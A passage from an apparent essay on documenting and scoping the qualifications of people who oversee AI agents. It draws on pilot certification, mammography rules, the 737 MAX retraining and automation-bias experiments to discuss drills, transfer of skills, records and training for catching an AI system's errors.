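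The Air Force's form is the closest model because it puts scores, weaknesses and restrictions in one document. Its main omission is the person's powers to intervene. A crew position may be standard enough that everyone knows what its holder can do, but an AI overseer's permissions vary from one company to the next.

### Training records and actual capacity

Thomas Loglisci, a doctoral candidate in education, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* that training records do not prove capacity. A typical record lists the date, course title, instructor and attendees. It can establish that required training took place, but not whether supervisors reinforced the lesson or whether staff apply it in their daily work. Loglisci worries that a tidy file makes an organisation look so well prepared that decision-makers stop looking further. He mentions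 investigations in healthcare, transport and public safety that found organisational failures despite documented training, but he names no cases and gives no figures. His main point hardly depends on them, because an attendance list contains no information about performance.

The engineer's training basis is an entry of this kind. The drill scores narrow the gap because they show what she did when given faulty changes. The observed limitation and any failed attempts show where the teaching did not work, and the expiry date limits how long a result counts. The restriction changes her daily work, so an auditor can check whether the second approvals exist.

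Loglisci, however, is mainly concerned with the capacity of institutions, while these fields describe one person. They do not show whether a second reviewer is available on a Friday afternoon or whether the engineer's manager tolerates delays. The commentary on Mondaq distinguishes between a stated control, the mechanism that makes it operate, and the evidence that it operated. The engineer's restriction is a stated control. The company also needs software that blocks a risky change until the second reviewer approves it, and a log of those approvals.

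In his article for The Regulatory Review, Loglisci also argues that the remedy is to read existing documents more carefully, without adding to them. This is good advice for anyone holding a course certificate, but a company that wants to know what its overseers catch has to collect different evidence, because an attendance list doesn't contain a hit rate. The company then faces the problem he describes again, because a table with thirteen completed rows looks even more complete than a sign-in sheet.

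### Surveillance and access

A record this detailed could also help an employer watch its staff. The number of sound changes the engineer wrongly stopped is a rough measure of how much she slows the work, and a manager could use it to rank reviewers or choose whom to dismiss. Overseers who expected this would have a reason to approve more changes, which would make them worse at the job.

Limits on what the record contains and what the employer may do with it would help. Air Education and Training Command prohibits comments that compare the candidate with other people, and tells commanders not to use a loss of qualification in place of disciplinary action. To study a problem across a unit, such as how crews use checklists, commanders can run separate evaluations that normally give nobody an overall rating. The engineer's company could likewise pool its reviewers' results without names to learn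 which faults the screen hides.

The company should also limit who can read the record. Under the ISO draft, a certification body tells anyone who asks whether a person holds a valid certificate and what it covers, but keeps most other information confidential. Air Force units keep a list of everyone's current qualifications, known as the Letter of Xs. The engineer's shift manager and second reviewer need to see her role, system, task class, powers, restriction and expiry date, along with what the record does not show. The company can limit the scores and failed attempts to the engineer, the examiner, the person who grants the qualification and anyone who later investigates an incident. The shift manager has little need for the "7 of 10" score, because the restriction already states what to do about it.

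These limits do not remove the worry, because an employer that holds the data can break its own rules. The Air Force is also an odd model for privacy, since its examiners may test people without notice. The objection is most serious where a company seeds everyday work with faults and scores every decision. It is weaker against occasional drills that staff know about, especially if the company agrees in writing when it will delete the results.

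### Blame and the right to contest

The record could also make it easier to blame the overseer. Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Accountability appeared to shift from the automated parts to the nearest operators, who had only limited knowledge, capacity or control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this one protects the technological system at the operator's expense, as MIT Technology Review explains.

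Suppose the agent corrupts the billing data after the engineer has approved the change. The company can produce a signed record showing that it trained and tested her and found her competent. Without that record, it would have had to explain why it had her approving changes.

However, the document is also evidence against the company, because it shows that the company knew she had missed three silent corruptions and had decided she needed a second reviewer. If nobody filled that role on the day, whoever drew up the rota is largely at fault. If she had taken the payments shift in June, the record would show that her manager had assigned her to work outside her qualification. For the record to protect her, she needs her own copy, and nobody should be able to alter the original unnoticed. The company should also log who assigned her to each shift, because otherwise only her name would be on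 the paperwork.

This defence is weaker when she makes a mistake within her scope. She caught all ten destructive deletions, so if she later lets one through, the record may make her look careless. Ten successes in a drill do not mean she will never miss one, and the company should keep backups in case she does. Elish's objection is still a good reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee, but it doesn't justify leaving the company ignorant of what its overseers miss.

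The engineer must also be able to contest the result. On the Air Force's form, her signature would mean that she had seen the contents and understood any restrictions, but not that she agreed. The ISO draft requires an appeals procedure. People who took no part in the original decision must decide the appeal or approve the outcome, and the certification body may not discriminate against someone for appealing.

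She might argue that the request behind one of the missed corruptions was ambiguous and the extra rows could have been intended. If the reviewers agree, the examiner should remove that item, making her score 7 of 9. She might instead show that the row comparison failed to load, in which case the company should repair the screen before sending her for more training. Reviewers can check either argument only if the company kept the proposed changes and a record of what the screen displayed. If she is shown the faults during an appeal, the examiner will need new ones for her next drill.

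## Why does the record not cover work outside the rehearsed scope?

The engineer's record does not support giving her the payments shift in June, because approving a payment is too different from approving a database change. Her manager could still make a reasonable case for the assignment, since she is careful, she caught 27 of the 30 seeded faults in March, and the two tasks look much alike.

### How to draw a scope

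Supervised tasks can differ along at least seven dimensions, and the engineer's move changes all of them.

| Dimension | Database changes in March | Payments in June |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Database agent, release 3.2 | An agent whose mistakes she has never seen |
| Subject matter | Tables, columns, access permissions | Suppliers, invoices, bank accounts |
| Type of failure | Deletions, wrong permissions, silent corruption | Altered account numbers, duplicate invoices, fraud by outsiders |
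| Interface | Review screen with a comparison of rows before and after | Payment list and separate logs |
| Pace | One queue, 50 changes a day | Three queues at once |
| Reversibility of harm | A backup can often undo a bad change | Money that has left is hard to recover |
| Powers of the overseer | Nothing happens until she approves | Payments may go out unless she objects |

A difference between tasks belongs in the scope if it changes what a fault looks like, what the overseer should do about it, or how long she has to do it. Many differences, such as a new colour for the "approve" button, change none of these, but moving the row comparison to a second page changes at least one.

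Reversibility affects how much doubt should be enough to stop an item, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the fault itself. With a backup available, the engineer can sensibly approve a change that looks slightly odd and watch what happens, but the same habit would be expensive when approving payments.

A company cannot drill every combination of settings. If each of the seven dimensions had only three settings, there would be 3⁷, or 2,187, tasks. Any usable scope therefore groups situations that nobody has tested separately, and the dispute is over how broad these groups can be.

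### The argument from sampling

The case against the payments shift has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The record is evidence from a sample of situations.
2. Whether an overseer detects a fault depends on cues specific to those situations.
3. Nothing in the sample shows how she performs where the cues differ.
4. The record therefore gives no ground for assigning her work in which the cues differ.

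The conclusion concerns the evidence and not her ability. She might turn out to be excellent at spotting false invoices, but nobody has looked.

The premise about sampling is hard to dispute. The overseer's perfect score on destructive deletions is evidence of how she would handle other deletions the examiner might have picked. No invoice could have appeared in the drill, so the score is not statistical evidence of how she would handle invoices.

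The other two premises are psychological claims that researchers have studied for over a century as "transfer". Near transfer is the use of a skill on a task that closely resembles the practised one, and far transfer is its use on a task that differs substantially in content or setting.

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained people to estimate the areas of paper shapes and found that the improvement carried over only in part to other sizes and shapes. They concluded that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Chase and Simon (1973) found a sharper limit in *Perception in Chess*. A chess master who saw a position from a real game for a few seconds could rebuild it far better than weaker players, but most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces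 were placed at random. The master had learned to recognise patterns from real games, and random boards contained few of them. The experiment had only three players, and later work found that experts keep a small advantage even on random boards.

These results support the premise about cues. The engineer may recognise a destructive deletion partly because she has seen hundreds of normal changes, but she has no comparable experience of normal invoices to help her spot a bad one.

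An engineer may not think to apply a general principle, such as checking an output against an independent source, to work she hasn't rehearsed. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak had participants read a story in which a general splits his army so that the parts converge on a fortress along several roads. The participants then tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Many more solved the problem when told that the story would help. Without the hint, people who had just read the solution often failed to use it. Similarly, an engineer who always opens the row comparison may not think to compare an account number with the supplier's original contract.

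The argument goes too far when it rules out all transfer, because the evidence for that claim is weaker. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, argued that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they used the term for very different distances. They proposed separate dimensions, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed and the purpose of the task. On this account, a slight change in one dimension is different from a change in all of them. If the only change were that the database agent could propose a new type of index, the company could still learn something from the engineer's March results.

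The sample therefore contains little evidence about work outside the rehearsed scope, rather than none, and nobody knows how much. The record doesn't justify letting the overseer supervise payments alone, but it can justify giving her less training than a newcomer would need. None of these experiments involved people who oversee AI systems, so they don't show how much less.

Her weaknesses may also carry over to more kinds of work than her strengths do. If she tends to approve whatever sets off no warning, as she did with the silent corruptions, she may do the same with false invoices. A manager can therefore use the record as a reason for caution about new work, even where it gives no reason for confidence.

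### Pilots who have not shown a circling approach

In a circling approach, a pilot descends on instruments towards one runway and then manoeuvres by eye, at low height, to land on another. Some airline training programmes do not fully check this manoeuvre. The pilot can still qualify, but the certificate records that the manoeuvre was not fully checked.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's test standards for airline pilots (FAA, 2019) include the example limitation "CL-65 CIRC APCH VMC ONLY". It means that the holder may fly a circling approach in a CL-65, a family of regional jets, only in visual meteorological conditions (VMC), when the weather is clear enough to fly by sight. To remove the limitation, the pilot must receive training in the manoeuvre in the same type of aircraft and then demonstrate it to an evaluator.

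Some pilots receive their first airline certificate and their CL-65 rating together without being checked on the circling approach. The FAA then places the limitation on both the certificate and the rating. A pilot can remove it from the certificate by flying a circling approach in any representative aircraft of the same class, but it stays on the CL-65 rating until the pilot demonstrates the manoeuvre in a CL-65. The engineer's company could likewise record separately that she can operate a veto switch and that she can do so on the payments agent.

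The FAA standards also limit the multi-engine rating to "center thrust" if the pilot took the test in an aircraft with no published minimum control speed, the speed below which a pilot may lose directional control after one engine fails. A pass in such an aircraft is no evidence that the pilot can handle that danger. Similarly, a pilot who takes the test in an aircraft that cannot fly on instruments gets a rating marked "VFR only" (visual flight rules). Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the pilot can remove that mark by passing a test on the instrument manoeuvres in the same type of aircraft.

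The circling rule is less strict than the argument from sampling would suggest, because pilots who have never demonstrated the full manoeuvre may still fly it in good weather. The FAA apparently accepts some extrapolation where a pilot can see the ground and the other traffic. A company could similarly let an overseer do an unrehearsed task under easy conditions, for instance by day, with one queue and a low limit on each payment.

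Even an unrestricted certificate may be based on a narrow range of practice. When the FAA changed how its inspectors approve circling approaches at training centres, a National Business Aviation Association official welcomed the change "after years of only practicing circling approaches at John F. Kennedy or Memphis airports" (NBAA, 2023). A certificate without the circling limitation doesn't show where the pilot practised. The FAA has kept the limitation, and the current edition of its *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024) still has a section on removing it.

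### Doctors who read a new kind of mammogram

The American rule for doctors who interpret mammograms is closer to AI oversight, because these doctors look for rare faults among mostly normal images. eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* requires a doctor to have at least 8 hours of training in a new mammographic modality before interpreting its images independently. A modality is a way of producing the image, so switching from film to digital mammography counts as a change.

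The patients, the anatomy and the cancers stay the same. The change mainly affects two of the engineer's seven dimensions, the system and the interface, but the regulation still does not let the doctor work alone on the basis of the old qualification. The 8-hour minimum also applies to the technologists who take the images and the physicists who survey the equipment. A mammography machine converted from one modality to another counts as a new unit and must be evaluated before a facility uses it on patients.

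Doctors who are already qualified need much less training to add a new modality. To qualify initially, a doctor normally needs 60 hours of education in mammography and must interpret at least 240 examinations under direct supervision within six months. The rule on new modalities requires eight hours of training, about an eighth as much, and does not require another 240 supervised readings.

The rule doesn't require a test either, so a doctor could sit through the 8 hours and learn little. It is good evidence that regulators treat a change of imaging technology as a limit on scope, but poor evidence that 8 hours is enough, so a company should not use that number for its AI overseers.

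### The Boeing 737 MAX

A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly a particular kind of aircraft, and the B-737 rating covers the whole 737 family, from the 737-100 to the 737 MAX. Pilots who already flew the MAX's predecessor could move to the MAX after a short computer course on the differences between the two models, without practising in a simulator. The FAA had evaluated the course and found it suitable before the MAX entered service.

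The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could repeatedly move the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), flight data from two accidents showed this danger. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

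In a draft published a month after the second 737 Max crash, an FAA board at first called for more teaching about MCAS but no additional simulator sessions, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Board Sees No Need for New Boeing 737 Max Simulator Training* (2019).

By November 2020 the FAA had reversed this position. FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) added requirements for training on MCAS, both on the ground and in flight, which pilots had to complete before flying the MAX. The flight training had five parts:

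- Each pilot, at the controls, experiences MCAS activating near a stall and recovers.
- Each pilot handles a stabiliser that moves without command, using the manual trim wheel.
- Each pilot uses manual trim during an approach, a go-around and a level-off.
- The crew sees the new monitor, which compares the two flight control computers, activate, and continues to a landing.
- The crew deals with a false sensor reading during take-off that makes the airspeed unreliable, then flies a go-around with the fault still present.

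Pilots who had already qualified on the MAX under its earlier software still had to complete the new training. Airlines had to document that each pilot had done so, and could not use a simulator for the training until it had been modified and tested to match the new aircraft. The FAA notice also extended some extra training to pilots of the previous 737 generation, because its warning and trim systems were similar and regulators' review of what was new about the MAX had found things those pilots needed to practise too.

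The crashes show that a manufacturer and a regulator, both with great expertise, can misjudge whether a new version is similar enough to the old one. They are not a clean test of the argument from sampling, because the flight control design was unsafe and the FAA required Boeing to change it as well as the training. Nobody can tell from the crashes how many of the crews would have recovered after a simulator session on the original design.

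The FAA report compares the two models item by item in a long table that Boeing proposed and the board validated. Even in the 2020 revision, the entry for MCAS records no change to flight characteristics or procedures and assigns it a low level of training. The simulator sessions come from a separate appendix. This kind of table describes each part as it normally works, so it can miss what a crew faces when the part fails and several alarms go off together.

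For AI systems, the equivalent document is the supplier's release note. The engineer's company should not rely on it alone. It could also run the old and new agents on the same requests to see which mistakes are new. The rules on expiry determine how such an update affects the date on her record.

### Giving credit for general expertise

An experienced overseer would object that some of her skills carry over to work outside the rehearsed scope. She knows how to pause an agent, how to phrase a refusal, when to call for help and how plausible a wrong answer can look. A company that ignored these skills would waste her time and its own money.

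A *difference drill* gives an overseer credit for the task she has already rehearsed and tests only what changes in the new one. The FAA does this when a pilot holds a rating marked "Second-In-Command Required" and wants to fly without a second pilot. Its standards omit the tasks on preflight preparation and stall prevention, for example, but retest instrument procedures, which the pilot must now manage alone.

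The more the new work differs from the rehearsed work, the larger the drill should be. The FAA report uses five levels, A to E, and the last column below shows how the engineer's company might adapt them.

| Level | Training method for pilots | When the FAA uses it | Possible use for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Handout or bulletin | Forgetting the change would not affect safety | The agent lists changes in a new order |
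| B | Lecture or computer tutorial | Systems work alike, but crews must understand the change | Warnings have new names |
| C | Interactive software or a trainer for one system | Crews must master a single system or procedure | The row comparison becomes a new tool |
| D | Simulator or other device in real time | Crews must combine several skills | The same agent, with three queues |
| E | The most realistic simulators, or the aircraft | Significant differences across the whole task | The payments agent |

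These levels can substantially reduce training. For example, pilots who know one model of a certain head-up display can qualify on another with level A self-study. But moving from the 737 Classic to the next generation's main flight displays takes at least 12 hours of interactive computer training, 6 hours in a training device and a period of supervised flying.

The required level can also depend on the direction of the move. A pilot moving from the previous generation to the MAX must complete the special simulator training, but one moving the other way needs only level B for the differences. The table lists moves between the oldest 737s and the MAX as "Not Evaluated", even though the same type rating covers both. Similarly, an engineer qualified on payments might need only a short lesson to supervise a simpler agent that files invoices, while someone who had only worked on invoices would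 need much more training to take over payments.

The MAX also shows the main risk of a difference drill, which is that it depends on somebody knowing what the differences are. If the examiner thinks only of altered account numbers, the engineer could pass and still approve every duplicate invoice. The examiner should therefore consult someone who knows payments and add a few faults that aren't on the list of expected differences. The engineer's move changes all seven dimensions, so her drill can omit little beyond the basics of operating an agent.

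### When nobody qualified is available

If the payments agent has work waiting at two in the morning, the qualified colleague is ill and nobody else has rehearsed payments, the right answer is often to pause the agent until someone qualified arrives. Suppliers may complain about a day's delay, but a late payment is easier to correct than one sent to a thief.

An emergency exists only when stopping would do serious harm. If the queue contains the wages of several thousand people, due by morning, strictly barring unrehearsed work could do more damage than letting a cautious engineer with no payments experience handle the queue.

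Other safety rules allow for such cases. Section 91.3 of the US flying rules lets the pilot in command depart from the general operating rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the pilot must send a written report if the FAA asks for one. Section 50.54 of the US nuclear regulations lets an operating plant depart from its licence conditions when that is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate action within the conditions is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first. This approval requirement is worth copying because it leaves the decision with a qualified person even when the usual conditions no longer apply, although neither rule was written to fill a gap in a shift.

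The company could write its own exception along these lines. A named senior manager, other than the one who is short of staff, authorises the engineer for one night and one purpose. The engineer releases wages only to accounts the company has paid before, and everything else waits. A payments specialist, from another firm if necessary, is available by telephone. The log records who authorised the exception, why the work could not be paused, what the engineer approved and when her authority ended. The next morning a qualified overseer reviews every payment.

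The authority should end automatically, because people are tempted to keep a temporary arrangement that works. The exception should never count as a qualification or make the next exception easier to obtain. The company should count exceptions by post rather than by person. If three engineers each cover payments once in a month, the post has a permanent shortage of qualified people, but a count by person would show only three isolated emergencies.

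### When narrow scopes leave posts unfilled

More often, a company has plenty of warning but too few overseers. Each boundary in a scope reduces the number who may take a given shift, and a small firm may have only two or three to start with. If the boundaries are so tight that every new database table falls outside them, staff will soon ignore the record.

Supervised practice can extend an overseer's scope without stopping the work. US mammography rules are a demanding example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a doctor who directly supervises joint readings must review, discuss and confirm the other doctor's diagnosis, then sign the report before it enters the patient's records. In payments, a qualified colleague would confirm each of the engineer's decisions before the money left. This protects the company during training, but it takes up the time of the qualified colleague, who is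 scarce.

Supervised work may also be a poor test of whether she catches faults. If one payment in 500 is bad, there is about a 67% chance that 200 supervised payments will include no bad ones. She could spend weeks beside her colleague, agree with him every time and never see a bad payment. Supervised work is a good way to learn what normal payments look like, and chess masters and radiologists seem to need the same familiarity with normal cases. But the company should add seeded faults before it lets her work alone.

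People who hold several qualifications may need less retesting than it seems. The FAA report recommends that pilots who fly more than one group of 737s alternate their proficiency checks between groups. Written questions or another approved method can then cover the differences between groups, as long as this does not lead to a gradual loss of skill. An overseer of two agents could similarly alternate full drills between them.

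Sometimes it is easier to change the work than to retrain the engineer. The company could make the payments agent wait for approval, show its requests on the review screen the engineer already knows and send them in a single queue during the day. That would remove the differences in powers and pace and much of the difference in interface. The engineer would still have to learn about invoices, fraud and the mistakes the agent makes.

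A company can widen a task class when drill results justify it. If a dozen overseers take drills on both column changes and index changes and score about the same on both, the two don't need separate scopes. If they do well on one and badly on the other, the scopes should stay separate, even if that makes scheduling harder.

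## What training prepares someone to catch an AI system's errors?

The training basis in the engineer's record doesn't show whether she had handled a silent corruption before the drill in which she missed three. This is a serious gap because the training with the best evidence is practice on the system's own errors, with feedback.

Supervised live work ranks second, followed by a general course in AI literacy, a warning about automation bias and, last, written guidance. Experiments support the first-place ranking fairly well, but they don't compare the other four methods with one another, so the order of those four is partly based on judgement.

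### Practice on the system's errors

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated spacecraft used by psychologists in Berlin. A participant monitors an automatic life-support system that regulates oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The participant can check this diagnosis by opening gauges and graphs, which disappear after ten seconds, while keeping up with two side tasks. Accepting a wrong diagnosis is an error of commission.

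Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on this simulation. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. In the test that followed, the first group checked the aid's advice significantly more thoroughly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few for a useful comparison of how often each group followed wrong advice.

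Manzey and colleagues ran a larger test with 88 engineering students. The aid carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis, much as the database agent waits for the engineer's approval. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early error, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.5%).

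In the longer sessions, students who had met the early error opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the error and slowly recovered as the aid kept being right, but they went on checking. Trainers should therefore watch what trainees do, because trainees' stated trust in an AI system may not show how carefully they check it.

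A single early error had this effect, which is encouraging for a company with little time for training. However, the participants were students, the longest sessions had only four half-hour blocks, and the early error occurred on the same day as the test. The experiment can't show whether the effect would last through months of work with an agent that is nearly always right.

### Which errors to practise on

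Practice seems to help mainly with the kind of failure a person has already encountered. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same simulation but trained people on missed alarms. They warned every participant that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, about half also encountered two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the experimenter told them after each training unit how well they had detected faults.

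At the first missed alarm in the test, 18% of the people with this practice failed to react in time, compared with 80% of those who had received only the warning. Later, when the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, the practice made no difference, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong advice. In the experiment with wrong diagnoses in training, by contrast, participants checked diagnoses more carefully afterwards but did not look at the gauges more often while the aid was silent.

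The missed-alarm study had only 23 participants, so its percentages are rough, but the pattern fits the older research on transfer. If the engineer practises only on changes that the agent wrongly labels as safe, she may not start looking for problems in unlabelled ones. Her training should include both kinds, with silent corruptions as well as deletions.

### Looking at the evidence and missing it

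In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it did not.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation at this point and asked the students what they had seen. Five of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed, but four of those five could not recall them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

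Telling the engineer to open the row comparison is therefore not enough. She might open it, see roughly what the agent's description led her to expect, and approve. It would be better for the trainer to ask her how many rows the change altered before she decides, then check her answer against the log. The trainer also learns what to correct this way, because someone who never opens the comparison needs a different lesson from someone who reads it properly but trusts the agent more.

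Feedback is especially important for faults that stay hidden. In the simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light red, so participants could see that the fault remained. Silent corruption gives no such sign, and the engineer could approve ten cases without finding out about any of them. Her trainer therefore has to tell her what she missed and show her the evidence she could have used. The spacecraft experiments did not vary the feedback, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from it.

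Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, were more pessimistic about training. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means eliminated, the later experiment is consistent with this, since 2 of the 44 students with the early error still accepted the final one. But a drop from 20.5% to 4.5% would still be worthwhile. The company should train for that reduction and keep its backups and second reviewer for the errors that remain.

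### Supervised live work

In supervised work, the engineer uses her actual screen and handles her actual workload, which a classroom may not reproduce, and she can ask her colleague why he hesitates over a change. But as with payments, real faults may be too rare for her to see many.

Long stretches without faults may even teach trainees to trust a system too much and check it too little. In the longer sessions of the 2012 experiment, students who had not encountered an early error trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks. In the earlier experiment, students who worked with a reliable aid gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues saw this partly as a sensible way to save effort, because the students still checked, on average, more than 90% of the essential readings. A trainee on an AI system may not yet know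 which evidence is essential, so she could skip checks that matter.

The colleague can counter this by letting the engineer decide before he gives any sign of his own view. He can also bring in faulty changes from past incidents and discuss her mistakes the same day. Supervised work ranks second because it allows this kind of correction. It would rank lower if the colleague only countersigned what she approved.

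### AI literacy courses

A general course explains how AI systems work and where they tend to fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such teaching, which covered the capabilities of language models, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

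Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive recommendations without errors and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which advice each participant had received then scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning.

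Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received faulty advice on only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with faulty advice would average 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but it could have another cause. The trial had no group without AI. A doctor who rejected all three bad recommendations would still have lacked the help that the other group received on those cases, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial also had no group without training, so it can't show whether the course helped. It does show that doctors with 20 hours of AI teaching can do considerably worse when the AI's advice is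 wrong, so a certificate from such a course is weak evidence that its holder will catch errors.

Showing accuracy cues on the screen may help people who have already taken a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating from the answers of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

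Both groups had AI training, so the gain came from the cues. The interval is wide, so the true gain could be quite small, and the trial did not compare cues with further training. The engineer's company might still try a similar cue before it buys another course. If she trains with a traffic light, her record should include this, because she may have learned to watch the light instead of the rows. The light could also be green for a bad change if all the models behind it made the same mistake.

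Some courses now combine teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then used a web application with an AI chatbot. The value of such an exercise for an overseer would depend on whether the chatbot made relevant mistakes and whether they learned which ones they had missed.

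### Warnings, guidance and the law

Warnings are easy to give, and a company can easily prove that it gave them. The missed-alarm experiment is a fair test of how little they may help, because all its participants had been told that the aid could fail. At the first missed alarm, 80% of those who had only been warned failed to react in time. At the next one, 22% failed to, close to the 18% among people who had practised, apparently because they had now experienced a real failure.

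Article 14 of the AI Act includes a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but an overseer can know about the bias and still approve a bad change. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that providers may treat the duty as one of mere notification. A provider could then add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual and do nothing more. The spacecraft experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of knowing about the bias, because its warning covered failures of the aid and not people's tendency to accept them.

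Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear whether lawmakers considered awareness enough, and argue that if it proves insufficient, Article 14 would require proportionate, evidence-based measures. They argue this mainly because the article requires oversight to be effective, a requirement that would mean little if nobody checked whether the awareness measures worked. They would extend the duty to deployers by reading "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2) together with Article 14. Their interpretation is plausible but does not bind courts.

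Even on this reading, a breach would be hard to prove. One bad approval rarely shows automation bias, because a careful overseer can make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and that re-enacting a company's oversight as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention. A company that keeps results from drills with known errors would have better evidence, since it would know which approvals were wrong and what the overseer had opened before each one.

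Training can also make overseers too quick to reject an AI system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers may have an incentive to make overseers reject too much, while the deployer and the people affected by the decisions suffer the consequences. The engineer already refused 12 sound changes in March. If her trainer showed her only faulty changes, she might learn to refuse anything unusual. Her practice should therefore include sound changes that look odd, with feedback when she refuses them by mistake.

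Written guidance ranks last because giving someone a document does not show that she has read it, let alone that she can apply it under pressure. It is still useful for facts that nobody should have to memorise, such as the agent's known faults and the database administrator's telephone number.

### Moral exercises

Some training aims at judgement more than error detection. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, propose structured group discussions inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants receive a description of an AI application and write down its risks and their recommendations. They then sit in a circle, and each reads their recommendations aloud without comment while the others take notes. In the full version, small groups then agree on a shortlist.

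Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies in 2024. Thirteen employees of an Italian digital services company spent half a day discussing an AI assistant the company was testing. Twenty participants at an AI ethics workshop in Germany had 90 minutes to discuss a fictional university's AI tutor, and 15 students took part in a third session, also 90 minutes long. The two shorter sessions left out the group work on a shortlist.

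The data were worksheets, participants' feedback and the organisers' observations. In the company's questionnaire, the average score was 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.2 for how far the exercise stimulated ethical reflection. Participants fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. These scores show that the employees liked the exercise, but not that anyone became better at oversight, because the participants did not search an AI system's outputs for faults and no comparison group took a different kind of training.

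Crafa and Scantamburlo aim to develop judgement rather than teach right answers, so this is not a failure on the method's own terms. Their approach suits disputes over whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. Such discussions might also make an overseer more willing to hold up a payment, though the pilots did not test that. The workshop participants tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which is useful to know when designing other training too. Crafa and Scantamburlo suspected that the topic seemed more theoretical to these participants than to the employees, who were discussing a tool their own company might adopt.

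A moral exercise could therefore appear in the engineer's record as a course she attended, but it should not count as practice with errors.

### What the training basis should record

An entry that gives only a course title and a number of weeks leaves out most of what mattered in the experiments. The table expands the engineer's entry, again with fictional details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Course | "Common mistakes of the database agent", two days, February 2026 |
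| Practice with errors | 3 hours, included in the course, on release 3.2 with the review screen in use in March |
| Error types met | 12 destructive deletions and 9 wrong permissions, mixed with 60 sound changes. No silent corruptions |
| Feedback | The trainer explained each missed fault and mistaken refusal on the same day, and showed the evidence on the screen |
| Supervised cases | 750 changes over three weeks. She decided before her colleague on 400. Two were faulty, both of them deletions |
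| Cues on the screen | The agent's own warnings. No independent accuracy rating |

The hours show how much practice she had, but none of the experiments establishes how many are enough. Someone might need one hour of practice for deletions and ten for silent corruption, so a company shouldn't treat total hours as a pass mark. The supervised cases also need a separate count of faulty ones. Only two of the 750 changes contained an error, so the total alone overstates her experience of catching them.

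The longer entry also changes how the company should read her March results. She stopped every fault of the two types she had practised on and missed only faults of a type she had never met. Her trainer should have her practise on silent corruptions, asking each time how many rows have changed, before she takes the new drill that could lift her restriction.

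## How should the drills be designed?

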